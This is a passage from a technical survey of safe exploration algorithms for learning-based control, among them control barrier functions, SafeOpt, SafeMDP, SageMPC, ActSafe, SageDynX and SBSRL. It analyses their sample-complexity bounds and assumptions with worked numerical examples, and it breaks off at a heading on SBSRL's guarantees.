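A control barrier function $g$ is positive inside the safe region and negative outside. In its basic form, it restricts the learner to inputs for which $g$ at the next state is at least $(1-\kappa)g(x)$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The state can then approach the boundary but can't cross it. Luo and colleagues add a margin for noise and require

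$$g\big(\hat f(x,u) + \hat A\phi(x,u)\big) - L\sigma\sqrt{2d\ln\frac{Hd}{\delta}} \;\ge\; (1-\kappa)\,g(x),$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$ and $\hat A$ is the matrix the learner has chosen for the episode. Among the policies that satisfy this condition, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Since the condition uses the chosen matrix and not the true one, safety depends on how wrong that matrix can be. Luo and colleagues assume that data collected beforehand make every matrix in the confidence region accurate to order $e$ at all states and inputs. They also assume that a barrier function valid for the nominal model is valid for the real system. The expected regret is then of order $\sqrt{k(k+d+H)H^3n}$, up to logarithms. This regret is measured against the best policy that satisfies the barrier condition under the true dynamics, and a safe policy that violates the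 condition could do better.

The safety guarantee is that $g$ never falls below about $-Le/\kappa$. Each step can add an error of $Le$, while the barrier condition removes only a fraction $\kappa$ of what has built up. With $L = 1$, $e = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, $g$ may fall to about $-0.1$, which is outside the safe region. In the theorem, $e$ stays at its initial value, so more episodes don't tighten this guarantee.

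Luo and colleagues state the guarantee for all episodes together, but the margin they define covers the noise in only one episode. Covering 1,000 episodes with the same total failure probability requires replacing $H$ with $1{,}000H$ inside the logarithm. For $d = 2$, $H = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this widens the margin by 43%.

In the wind simulation without obstacles, the learner scored −118.6 after ten episodes, compared with −117.6 for a planner that was given the true wind. A version that planned using its current best estimate scored −152.0, because it never found the area where a strong wind would have carried it towards the goal.

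## What can be guaranteed if only the safety constraint is unknown?

Luo and colleagues' learner could leave the safe region because its model of the dynamics contained errors. If the dynamics are known exactly, the remaining danger is that the learner enters a place it wrongly believes to be safe. For example, a car may have to drive among unmapped obstacles even after engineers have measured its handling on a test track.

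Prajapat and colleagues treat this problem in their 2024 paper. The state moves in continuous time according to $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where $f$ is known. The agent is safe as long as $q(x) \ge 0$, where $q$ is an unknown function of the state. At any state it visits, the agent can measure $q(x)$ with noise. The paper's finite-time bound counts these measurements. The agent never revises $f$, so the result is not about learning the dynamics, although the abstract's description of guaranteed exploration of non-linear systems is easy to misread that way.

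The measurements must show that the system is close to violating the safety constraint before it does so, as when a sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle instead of only detecting collisions.

### Certifying a place before going there

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, studied a version of the problem without dynamics. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the maximum of an unknown function, and every value it samples has to stay above a threshold. They tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Without dynamics, the learner can try any setting it knows to be safe, whatever it tried before. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) attributes the setting's simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees to this freedom.

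Safe exploration starts from a safe seed, because a GP without data certifies nothing. Its confidence band for $q$ is centred on zero, so the lower edge is negative everywhere. Measurements at the seed then raise the lower edge nearby. Let $q_n^-(x)$ and $q_n^+(x)$ be the lower and upper edges after $n$ measurements. They define two sets:

$$S_n^- = \{x : q_n^-(x)\ge 0\}, \qquad S_n^+ = \{x : q_n^+(x)\ge 0\}.$$

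The pessimistic set $S_n^-$ contains the states that are safe under every function inside the band. The optimistic set $S_n^+$ contains the states that could still turn out to be safe. As the learner collects data, the pessimistic set can only grow and the optimistic set can only shrink, because it keeps the tightest edges of the band found so far.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the band contains $q$ at every state and after every measurement. If it does, then $q(x) \ge q_n^-(x) \ge 0$ throughout the pessimistic set, so an agent that never leaves this set is safe for the whole run.

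The distance at which one measurement can certify states as safe depends on the measured value. With an RBF kernel of length scale $\ell$, a norm bound $B = 2$ and negligible noise, $\sqrt{\beta_n}$ is 2. If the learner measures $q = 1$ at the seed, the lower edge at distance $r$ is $k - 2\sqrt{1-k^2}$, with $k = e^{-r^2/(2\ell^2)}$. This is non-negative up to $r = 0.47\,\ell$, so states within that distance are certified. A measurement of 0.2 certifies only states within $0.10\,\ell$, so the agent has to take smaller steps as it approaches danger. In both cases the upper edge is positive everywhere, so the optimistic set is still the whole domain.

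SafeOpt samples from only part of the pessimistic set. According to *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), it considers settings that might be optimal and expanders, which are settings that might enlarge the safe set. From both groups, it picks the setting with the largest uncertainty.

### Getting there and back

A robot has to travel to each measurement through safe states, and it must not arrive somewhere it can't leave. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, added these requirements for finitely many states with known, deterministic transitions. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, visits a state only if three conditions hold:

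- The state is safe, according to the lower edge and a known Lipschitz constant.
- The agent can reach it from the states it has already cleared.
- From there, the agent can return to those cleared states through states that are certified safe.

The return path may take many steps, but the agent must know that it exists before setting out. Similarly, there must be a safe path between any two states in the seed. A single state is enough for the seed if the agent can remain there.

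Turchetta and colleagues tested their algorithm, SafeMDP, on a simulated rover exploring a 120 by 70 metre map of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm used a limit of 25° for caution. The map included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. A version that checked slopes but not the way back soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. A version that checked the way back but ignored slopes crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. SafeMDP stayed out of the crater and explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations.

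The experiment used a much narrower band than the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues set $\beta = 2$, which puts the lower edge 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. A normal variable falls below that edge about 8% of the time. The theorem requires $\beta_n = 2B + 300\,\gamma_n\ln^3(n/\delta)$, where $B$ bounds the squared norm. For 1,000 measurements, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_n = 10.8$, the band would extend nearly 1,800 standard deviations either side of the mean, and the rover would hardly have moved.

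### The theorem for continuous domains

A grid becomes impractical when the state has several coordinates. A simple wheeled robot has five (two for position, plus speed, heading and turning rate), so 100 grid points per coordinate give ten billion states. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* notes that most methods for safe exploration rely on discretising the domain.

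Prajapat and colleagues replace the search over grid points with an optimal control problem, which looks for a whole trajectory at once. Let $X_n$ be a set of states where the agent can safely remain, starting with the seed $X_0$. For any set $S$, let $R(S)$ contain every state that the agent can visit on a trajectory of duration $T$ that starts and ends in $X_n$ and stays inside $S$ throughout. The agent then repeats these steps:

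1. Find a trajectory that stays in the pessimistic set, starts and ends in $X_n$, and passes through a state where the confidence width is at least $\varepsilon$. If there is none, stop.
2. Move within the pessimistic set to the start of the trajectory, and follow it to the uncertain state.
3. Measure $q$, update the GP, and follow the rest of the trajectory back to $X_n$.

The theorem needs five assumptions. Two are those of the counting argument, now applied to $q$: its RKHS norm is at most a known $B$, and $\beta_n\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. The other three concern the sets $X_n$ and $R(S)$:

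- **Safe return sets.** Each $X_n$ lies in the pessimistic set and contains all earlier ones. The agent can stay in it indefinitely, and can travel between any two of its states in time $T_c$ without leaving the pessimistic set.
- **Regular reachable sets.** These sets have no parts that are infinitely thin, and no parts that touch only at a single point.
- **Access to the boundary.** If the agent can't safely go further, the reason is either that it has reached the edge of the pessimistic set or that it could not go further even without the unknown constraint.

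Write $S$ for the truly safe states, where $q \ge 0$, and $S^\varepsilon$ for those with a margin of at least $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent is safe at all times and stops after some number $n \le n^*$ of measurements, at which point

$$R(S^\varepsilon) \subseteq R(S_n^-) \subseteq R(S).$$

Here $n^*$ is the largest integer satisfying $n/(\beta_n\gamma_n) \le C/\varepsilon^2$, the limit from the counting argument, with $\gamma_n$ now computed for $q$. The two inclusions define maximum safe exploration up to $\varepsilon$, which means the agent has certified every state it could visit and return from while keeping $q$ at or above $\varepsilon$, and no unsafe state. Each measurement takes at most $T + T_c$, so the exploration takes at most $n^*(T+T_c)$.

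For example, if $q$ is linear on the unit disc, the safe region is a half-disc whose orientation is unknown. The earlier limit of about 17,000 measurements for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ then applies, with the paper's own confidence scaling. At ten seconds per trip, these measurements would take about 47 hours.

Requiring safety doesn't increase $n^*$, because the counting argument holds wherever the agent is allowed to measure. The constraint $q$ also often depends on fewer variables than the dynamics do, which helps. For a car avoiding obstacles, $q$ depends on two position coordinates, so with a Matérn kernel of smoothness $\nu = 5/2$, $n^*$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-4.7}$. For the five-variable dynamics of a cart-pole, the same argument gave no bound.

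### What the continuous version gained

The theorem of Turchetta and colleagues also gives a finite limit on the number of measurements, but it multiplies $C/\varepsilon^2$ by the number of safely reachable states. In the half-disc example, a grid with spacing 0.1 has about 157 such states. Even with the narrower band of the 2024 paper, the limit rises from 17,000 measurements to about 4.5 million. Halving the spacing raises it to about 20 million, although the problem is the same.

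The factor comes from treating the expansions of the safe set one at a time. In the worst case, each expansion adds one grid point, and the proof then counts a full new round of measurements to bring the agent's uncertainty below $\varepsilon$. The 2024 proof adds up squared widths over the whole run, so measurements taken before an expansion still count after it. This argument doesn't need a continuous domain, so it would probably remove the factor on a grid as well, provided that the agent stops only when its safe set has finished growing.

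Any sufficiently uncertain state is enough, so the agent can also choose one near its goal. SafeMDP requires the agent to travel to the most uncertain expander, which may be at the far end of the safe region.

### Why exploration ends at the right place

Suppose the agent has stopped but has missed part of $R(S^\varepsilon)$. Some trajectory leads into the missed part while keeping $q \ge \varepsilon$, and at some point it leaves the region that the agent can safely visit. By the assumption on access to the boundary, it leaves at the boundary of the pessimistic set, where the lower edge of the band is zero. The upper edge is at least $\varepsilon$ there, because the true value of $q$ is at least $\varepsilon$. The band therefore has width at least $\varepsilon$ at a state that the agent can visit and return from, so the agent would not have stopped.

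The assumption is essential here. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can turn only anticlockwise, with an obstacle somewhere on its circle. To learn about the obstacle, the pendulum has to approach the edge of its pessimistic set, but once there it can't turn back. No safe algorithm can therefore explore this part of the circle.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for locally controllable systems, which can reach all states near a given trajectory through small changes in input. They list cars, wheeled robots and drones as examples. However, the proof assumes unlimited inputs. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. At that speed, it can't return once it is within 10 metres of the edge of the pessimistic set, which violates the assumption. They suggest adding the input to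 the state and treating its rate of change as the new input, but that doesn't seem to help here because the limit on braking remains. This probably matters little in practice for a car, which can drive the same route slowly and measure close to the edge.

The agent can learn only the region connected to its seed. If an unsafe strip separates two safe areas, every path between them passes through states with $q < 0$. A valid lower edge is negative there too, so the pessimistic set never contains a complete path, however much data the agent collects. In a problem without dynamics, a learner could in principle jump across the strip if its kernel allowed it to certify a distant setting as safe.

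The margin $\varepsilon$ can cut off large areas as well. If the only way into a room is a corridor where $q$ never exceeds 0.05, exploration with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is not guaranteed to reach the room, even if the room is entirely safe. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would include the room but require more measurements.

The time limit $T$ has a similar effect if the return set is a single point. A robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second and $T = 20$ seconds can never get more than 10 metres from home. The return set may therefore grow during exploration. For a car, it can contain all the places where the car can stand still inside the pessimistic set, with some margin, provided that these places form a connected region. The car then only has to stop to return.

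### How SageMPC saves time

The basic algorithm explores everything it can and returns to $X_n$ after every measurement. SageMPC is a faster version that directs exploration toward a goal and uses model predictive control, which repeatedly computes a plan from the current state and carries out only its first part. SageMPC can also use a Lipschitz bound on $q$.

If the engineer knows that $q$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, a state $x$ is safe whenever some state $z$ satisfies $q_n^-(z) - L\lVert x-z\rVert \ge 0$, because $q$ can fall by at most $L\lVert x-z\rVert$ between $z$ and $x$. In the earlier example with $q = 1$ at the seed, the norm bound implies $L = 2/\ell$, which extends the certified distance only from $0.47\,\ell$ to $0.50\,\ell$. If the engineer knows that $L$ is $0.5/\ell$, the distance becomes $2\,\ell$.

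The agent can then restrict its measurements to expanders, which here are reachable states that the Lipschitz bound certifies but whose lower edge is zero or negative. These include the boundary of the enlarged safe set wherever the unknown constraint limits the set's growth. The proof above needs a small width only at these boundary states, so its conclusion still holds. The limit $n^*$ doesn't change, since the agent still measures only states whose width is at least $\varepsilon$.

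For goal-directed exploration, the engineer supplies a loss, such as the squared distance to a destination. The agent computes two goals, both states where it can remain at rest. The optimistic goal has the lowest loss among the states the agent could visit and return from if $q$ were $\varepsilon$ below the upper edge. The pessimistic goal has the lowest loss among the states the agent has already certified. If the pessimistic goal is at least as good, the agent goes there and stops exploring. Otherwise it measures at the sufficiently uncertain state nearest to the optimistic goal. This directs the agent to look for a way around obstacles, whereas an agent that simply moved to the best certified state could get stuck against a wall with the destination behind it.

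This agent also stops within $n^*$ measurements. If no sufficiently uncertain state is left, the certified region contains every candidate for the optimistic goal, so the pessimistic goal can't be worse. From then on, the agent's loss is no higher than at the best resting state in $R(S^\varepsilon)$. If losses differ by at most $\bar\rho$, the average regret after time $\tau$ is at most

$$\frac{\bar\rho\, n^*(T+T_c)}{\tau}.$$

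The total regret therefore stays bounded however long the agent runs, whereas the bounds for learning unknown dynamics grow with time. That bound can still be large. With $\bar\rho = 1$ and the 47 hours from the half-disc example, the bound on the average regret takes up to 197 days to fall to 0.01.

Re-planning removes most of the return trips. After a measurement, SageMPC plans from its current state to the next uncertain state and from there to $X_n$. If it can't find a new plan, it can follow the unused part of the old one, which still leads back to $X_n$ and remains safe because the pessimistic set never shrinks.

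Re-planning could make the agent stop too early. From its current position, it may be unable to visit any uncertain state and return in time, even though it could do so from elsewhere in $X_n$. SageMPC therefore lets the planner violate the width requirement at a penalty. If the best plan violates it, the agent follows its old plan back to $X_n$ and searches again from there. The agent measures only where the width is at least $\varepsilon$, so $n^*$ and the guarantee on the final loss still apply. Prajapat and colleagues report that this detour was rarely necessary in their simulations.

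## What can be guaranteed if the dynamics themselves are unknown and safety must hold?

SageMPC assumes known dynamics, so it can check one predicted trajectory against the constraints and rely on reaching the state chosen for measurement. When the dynamics are unknown, an agent has to check its plan against many possible models, and the plan may not lead to the chosen state. The algorithms ActSafe, SageDynX and SBSRL have finite-sample guarantees for this problem. All three model the dynamics with Gaussian processes and need a safe seed, but they guarantee different kinds of safety.

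### Safe on average or safe at every step

In ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, every state and input has a known cost between 0 and $c_{\max}$. A policy $\pi$ is safe if its expected total cost over an episode, $J_c(\pi)$, is at most a budget $b$. Suppose a drone incurs a cost of 1 for each time step in which it touches a wall, and the budget is 0.05. By Markov's inequality, a safe policy touches a wall in at most 5% of episodes. Over 1,000 learning episodes, that allows up to 50 with a collision on average.

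SageDynX (Prajapat et al., 2025) must keep the state and the input inside permitted sets for the whole run, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This stricter guarantee needs bounded noise, because Gaussian noise can move the drone any distance in a single step, so no policy could keep it off the walls in a long enough run.

ActSafe's theorem assumes Gaussian noise because its proof relies on noise to mask small model errors. No system satisfies the assumptions of both theorems exactly.

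### How ActSafe enlarges its safe set

ActSafe begins with an expansion phase that does not use the reward. Before each episode, it chooses a policy from a set $S_n$ of policies certified as safe, and a plausible model, that together give the largest expected sum of uncertainties along the trajectory. This is OPAX's optimistic planning restricted to safe policies. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe enters its second phase and chooses the policy in $S_n$ with the highest worst-case reward over the plausible models.

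The expansion phase is necessary because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set. A learner that only pursues reward may never collect the data needed to certify that policy as safe.

To certify a new policy $\pi$, ActSafe compares it with a policy $\pi'$ that is already in the set. Let $P_n(\pi')$ be the highest expected cost of $\pi'$ under any plausible model. The new policy joins the set if

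$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le b.$$

The distance $D$ limits how much more $\pi$ can cost than $\pi'$ on the real system. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the inputs that the two policies choose at step $t$, then

$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[\min\{L_c\Delta_t,\,2c_{\max}\} + Hc_{\max}\min\left\{\frac{L_f\Delta_t}{\sigma},\,1\right\}\right],$$

where the expectation runs over trajectories of $\pi'$, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics. The first term covers the cost of the different input itself. The second covers its consequences, because a different input changes the next state and with it the cost of the remaining steps.

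If the true dynamics are among the plausible models, then $J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le b$. By induction, every policy that enters the set is safe.

### Small noise makes the policy distance useless

The second term of $D$ contains $\Delta_t/\sigma$, so it grows as the noise shrinks. Take $H = 20$, $c_{\max} = L_c = L_f = 1$, and two policies whose inputs differ by 0.001 at every step. $D$ is about 4 when $\sigma = 0.1$ and about 40 when $\sigma = 0.01$. Since an episode can cost at most 20, the larger value gives no information about the new policy, even though the two policies are nearly identical.

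The proof compares the distributions of the next state under the two policies. When the noise is large, the distributions overlap almost completely, so the remaining cost must be similar on average. When the noise is small, they barely overlap, even if their centres are close together. The proof then allows for up to $Hc_{\max}$ of extra cost over the rest of the episode, because it doesn't use the fact that nearby states often have similar futures.

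This also determines how many expansions ActSafe needs. Suppose each certified policy leaves 1 unit of the budget unused. The next policy's inputs can then differ from the certified policy's by at most 0.00025 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.000025 for $\sigma = 0.01$. Reaching a policy that applies 0.1 more torque throughout takes about 400 expansions in the first case and 4,000 in the second.

As and colleagues use a simpler safe set in practice, which contains all policies whose expected cost is within the budget under every plausible model. It can contain policies that are far from every previously certified one, so it isn't a subset of $S_n$ in general, although they describe it as one. Its policies are still safe because the true dynamics are among the plausible models. The simpler set also avoids the problem with small noise because it doesn't use $D$. However, the sample bound is for $S_n$.

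### What ActSafe's theorem guarantees

The theorem compares ActSafe with the best policy in $R_E$, the set of policies a learner would have certified after $E$ rounds if it knew the expected cost of every certified policy to within $\varepsilon$. In each round, the learner would add all policies close enough to one already certified.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, ActSafe is safe in every episode, and its final policy earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best policy in $R_E$ once

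$$\frac{n}{\gamma_n\beta_n^2} \ge \frac{(E+1)\,H^6\,C^4}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{d}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the state, the GP's initial uncertainty is at most 1, and $C$ is $1+\sqrt d$ times the largest of 1, $c_{\max}$ and the highest reward per step. For Matérn kernels, the left-hand side is guaranteed to become large enough only if $D$, the joint dimension of state and input, is less than $\nu$.

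Doubling the episode length multiplies the right-hand side by 64. If the user keeps the accuracy per step fixed instead of the accuracy per episode, $\varepsilon$ doubles too, so the factor is 16.

The power of six comes from three factors of $H$ in the bound on the error in an episode's predicted cost. The first arises because a model error at one step can change the cost of all the remaining steps. The second comes from the same effect when the learner plans its exploration with a wrong model. The third comes from adding up uncertainties over an episode's steps. The error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ episodes, so the number of episodes needed grows with the square of $H^3$, which is $H^6$.

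ActSafe's expansion phase doesn't depend on the reward, yet for fixed $E$ its count grows more slowly than the $H^{11}/\varepsilon^4$ of OPAX's result for unknown tasks. The improvement seems to come from the exploration objective. ActSafe adds up the uncertainties $\sigma_n$ and bounds their sum directly, whereas OPAX bounds their squares at the same rate and then takes a square root.

The factor $E+1$ appears because the proof counts a full round of episodes for each expansion. The number of grid states appears in the theorem of Turchetta and colleagues for the same reason.

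The proof needs a factor of $1/\sigma$ in the constant $C$, which appears in the appendix but is missing from the main text. With this factor, lowering $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the right-hand side by about 5,000, not counting any increase in $E$. For a system of the pendulum's size with $H = 20$, $\sigma = 0.1$, costs and rewards between 0 and 1, and a permitted loss of 0.1 per step, the right-hand side is $2.4\times10^{12}$ even when $E = 0$. If $\gamma_n\beta_n^2$ were only 1 and each episode took one second, the expansion phase would still last about 75,000 years.

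### Exploring without resets

SageDynX starts in a safe region $X_0$, which may grow to $X_n$ like the return set of SageMPC. Here the agent must be able to stay in the region under every plausible model and, ignoring noise, to travel between any two of its states within $\Delta H$ steps. The paper, whose first version appeared in September 2025 as *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, also contains a more basic algorithm that explores everything it safely can. That algorithm repeats two steps:

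1. Find a policy for the next $H_c = H + \Delta H$ steps that satisfies all constraints and ends in $X_n$ under every plausible model and every possible noise sequence. Under at least one plausible model, its noise-free trajectory must also pass through a point where the confidence width is at least $\varepsilon_d$. If there is no such policy, stop.
2. Run the policy, and update the model with all the measurements.

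The agent can use the most favourable model to plan its search for information, because the safety check covers all the others. Either the real trajectory passes near the uncertain point, or the model was wrong somewhere along the way and the data from that place correct it, as in the method of Mania and colleagues. For example, if a drone is blown off course before it reaches a poorly understood air current, it still collects useful data.

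### How errors grow along a plan

Prajapat and colleagues make this argument precise with a second, smaller threshold $\varepsilon_c$. They prove that every plan found with threshold $\varepsilon_d$ produces at least one measurement where the width is at least $\varepsilon_c$.

Suppose that the width stays below $\varepsilon_c$ along the whole real trajectory. Let $e_h$ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after $h$ steps, $b_w$ the noise bound, and $L$ and $L_w$ the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and of the width under the policy. The width at the predicted state is then less than $\varepsilon_c + L_we_h$, which also limits the model error there. Adding the noise and the distance already present gives

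$$e_{h+1} \le (L+L_w)\,e_h + \varepsilon_c + b_w.$$

After $h$ steps the distance is therefore at most $(\varepsilon_c+b_w)\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}(L+L_w)^i$. At the step where the plan has width $\varepsilon_d$ or more, the width at the real state is lower by at most $L_w$ times this distance. To rule out a width below $\varepsilon_c$ there, it is enough to set

$$\varepsilon_d = \varepsilon_c + L_w(\varepsilon_c+b_w)\sum_{i=0}^{H_c-1}(L+L_w)^i.$$

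The main text of the paper gives a different formula, $\varepsilon_d = \varepsilon_c + L_wL_H(\varepsilon_c+b_w)$, where $L_H = 1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}$ and $H$ stands for the full length of the plan. The sum has the same form, but $L$ replaces $L+L_w$. For $L = 1.1$, $L_w = 0.5$, $\varepsilon_c = 0.01$ and a plan of 20 steps, this matters a great deal:

| Formula for $\varepsilon_d$ | No noise | Noise bound 0.01 |
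|---|---|---|
| Main text, growth factor $L$ | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Proof, growth factor $L+L_w$ | 101 | 201 |

With two state coordinates, $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the width before any data is at most 9.4. Under the formula from the proof, the agent would stop at once because it could never find a width of 101. Without noise, reducing $\varepsilon_d$ to 0.30 would require $\varepsilon_c = 0.00003$. The limit on the number of updates grows as $1/\varepsilon_c^2$, so it would be at least 110,000 times higher.

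The smaller formula can probably still be proved if the planner uses only models with Lipschitz constant $L$. The term $L_we_h$ enters the recursion because the proof evaluates the model error at the predicted state. With such a model, the proof could evaluate the error at the real state instead, where the width is below $\varepsilon_c$. The true dynamics also have Lipschitz constant $L$, so this restriction would not exclude them.

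Either way, the tolerance grows exponentially with the length of the plan unless the growth factor is below 1. With the proof's formula and a fixed $\varepsilon_d$, going from 20 to 40 steps divides $\varepsilon_c$ by about 12,000 and so multiplies the number of updates by at least 150 million. ActSafe's factor is much smaller, at 64, because of Gaussian noise. Prajapat and colleagues point out that the comparison is less uneven than it looks, because polynomial bounds such as that of Kakade and colleagues also limit the total cost of the worst policy. For a linear system with quadratic costs, a stabilising policy ensures this and corresponds to $L < 1$ in a suitable norm, which also removes the exponential growth from $L_H$.

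### The exploration theorem and its noise floor

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that the dynamics have a known bound on their RKHS norm and are Lipschitz, that the safe region $X_n$ has the properties above with a margin $\varepsilon$ from all constraints, and that $\beta_n\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$:

- The state and the input satisfy the constraints at all times.
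- The basic algorithm stops after at most $n^*$ model updates, where $n^*$ is the largest integer with $\dfrac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}\gamma_{n^*}} \le \dfrac{8H_c}{\varepsilon_c^2\ln(1+H_c\sigma^{-2})}$.
- When it stops, it has certified essentially every policy that keeps a margin of $\varepsilon$ from the constraints on the true system, returns to the safe region within $H$ steps, and is connected to a certified policy.

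"Connected" means the policy can be changed gradually into a certified one while keeping the margin throughout. Certification also includes up to $\Delta H$ extra steps, in which the agent moves from its current position to the start of the new policy.

Each update takes $H_c$ steps, so the exploration ends after at most $n^*H_c$ steps. As in the 2024 theorem, this bound has no factor like ActSafe's $E+1$, but it can still be large. For a linear system with one state, one input, $B = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon_c = 0.1$ and plans of 20 steps, the limit is about 3 million plans, or 59 million transitions.

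The user can't choose $\varepsilon$ freely. Even if the agent learned the dynamics perfectly, noise would make two runs of the same policy differ, and the margin has to absorb this difference. If the policies have Lipschitz constants of at most 1, the proof requires

$$\varepsilon > 4\sum_{j=0}^{H_c-1}(L+L_w)^j\,\big(\varepsilon_d + L_wL_{H_c-j-1}\,b_w\big).$$

Since $\varepsilon_d$ contains the noise bound $b_w$, the right-hand side can't fall below a fixed multiple of $b_w$, however small $\varepsilon_c$ is. For $L = 1.1$, $L_w = 0.5$ and 20 steps, this multiple is about 800 million. Any realistic noise then requires a margin larger than the permitted region, which leaves nothing for the theorem to apply to. If feedback reduces the constants to $L = 0.8$ and $L_w = 0.1$, the multiple is 46, and a noise bound of 0.01 gives a margin of 0.46. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for systems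 in which the policy brings nearby trajectories closer together. Without noise, $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the user likes.

Noise thus has opposite effects in the two theorems. ActSafe's guarantee becomes worthless as the noise vanishes, and this is where SageDynX's is strongest.

### Stopping when the task is solved

An agent with a particular task doesn't need to explore every safe policy. SageDynX therefore compares two values before each update. The optimistic value is the highest reward that any plausible model allows over $H$ steps, from any start in the safe region. The pessimistic value is a lower bound on the reward of the best policy that is certified with a small margin. The agent computes this bound by predicting the reward with the mean model and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty along the trajectory. It stops exploring when the two values are close, because further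 exploration can't improve the policy by much.

Until then, it looks for a safe plan with a width of at least $\varepsilon_d$, preferring one that serves the task, for example by staying close to the optimistic trajectory. Like SageMPC, it replans after each informative measurement and interrupts exploration to return to $X_n$ only if it finds no informative plan from its current state.

Theorem 2 adds the assumption that the agent already knows the dynamics inside the safe region to within $\varepsilon_c$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the optimisation problems then have solutions, the agent is safe at all times, and it stops after at most $n^*$ updates. Its final policy earns at least as much as the best policy that meets the conditions of Theorem 1, from the best starting state in the safe region, minus at most

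$$3L_r\,\varepsilon_d\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}L_h + L_rL_HL_{\Delta H}(\varepsilon_c+b_w),$$

where $L_r$ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward under the policy. The permitted loss can easily exceed the reward at stake. With $L_r = 1$, $L = 1.1$, $H = 20$ and the more favourable value $\varepsilon_d = 0.30$, the first term is about 330, whereas rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 20. Limiting this term to 2, or a tenth of the highest possible reward, takes $\varepsilon_d = 0.0018$.

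The safety guarantee covers the whole run, but the guarantee on rewards covers only a finite horizon. Prajapat and colleagues expect that a similar result for an infinite horizon would need more complex tools. They also note that planning for every possible noise sequence may be too cautious, and that one could use a weaker, probabilistic constraint instead.

### Replacing all models with a finite sample

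ActSafe requires finding the highest expected cost among infinitely many plausible models. This is intractable in general, so its implementation uses heuristics that the theorem doesn't cover. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose SBSRL to close this gap in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. As in ActSafe, the system is episodic with Gaussian noise, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost is within a budget. SBSRL draws $M$ models at random from a Gaussian process and searches for one policy that satisfies a slightly tightened budget under each of them.

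The safety argument needs at least one of the sampled models to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. Vignola and colleagues use a lemma from other work by Prajapat and co-authors to calculate how many samples this takes. For one coordinate, let $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ be the probability that a random function from the process, centred on zero, stays within $\zeta$ of zero at every point. If the true dynamics differ from the prior mean by a function of RKHS norm at most $B$, the chance that a sample lands within $\zeta$ of them is lower by a factor of at most $e^{-B^2/2}$. All $d$ coordinates have to be close at once, so a single sample succeeds with probability at least

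$$p = e^{-d\,(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}.$$

All $M$ samples miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$. This is no more than $\delta$ once $M \ge \ln\delta/\ln(1-p)$, which is about $\ln(1/\delta)/p$ when $p$ is small.

| $d$ | $B$ | $\phi(\zeta)$ | Samples $M$ for $\delta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 66,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.9 | 160 million |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 11 billion |

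The second row shows the approximate effect of halving $\zeta$ for a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$ and $D = 3$, for which $\phi(\zeta)$ grows like $\zeta^{-D/\nu}$. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

These samples are models that a computer generates, so obtaining them takes computing time but no drone flights. The number of episodes depends on how quickly real data reduce the uncertainty, and sampling more models can't replace those data.

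The closest sampled model may still be wrong by $\zeta$ in each coordinate, so a policy that meets the budget under this model might exceed it on the real system. The lemma that As and colleagues use for Gaussian noise limits the difference in expected cost to

$$H^2c_{\max}\frac{\sqrt d\,\zeta}{\sigma}.$$

Lowering the budget by this amount on every sampled model is therefore enough for safety. With $H = 20$, $c_{\max} = 1$, $d = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the reduction is 5.7 for $\zeta = 0.001$ and 57 for $\zeta = 0.01$. A reduction of 57 is useless because the total cost of an episode is at most 20. A long horizon or small noise requires a smaller $\zeta$, and $M$ then grows exponentially in $\phi(\zeta)$.

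A weaker guarantee requires far fewer samples. If a policy fixed in advance is safe under 59 independently sampled models, then with 95% confidence it is safe for at least 95% of models drawn from the same distribution. Scenario optimisation uses guarantees of this type. But the true dynamics are one fixed function that may be among the remaining 5%, so the lemma requires a sample close to every function that the norm bound allows.

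### What SBSRL guarantees

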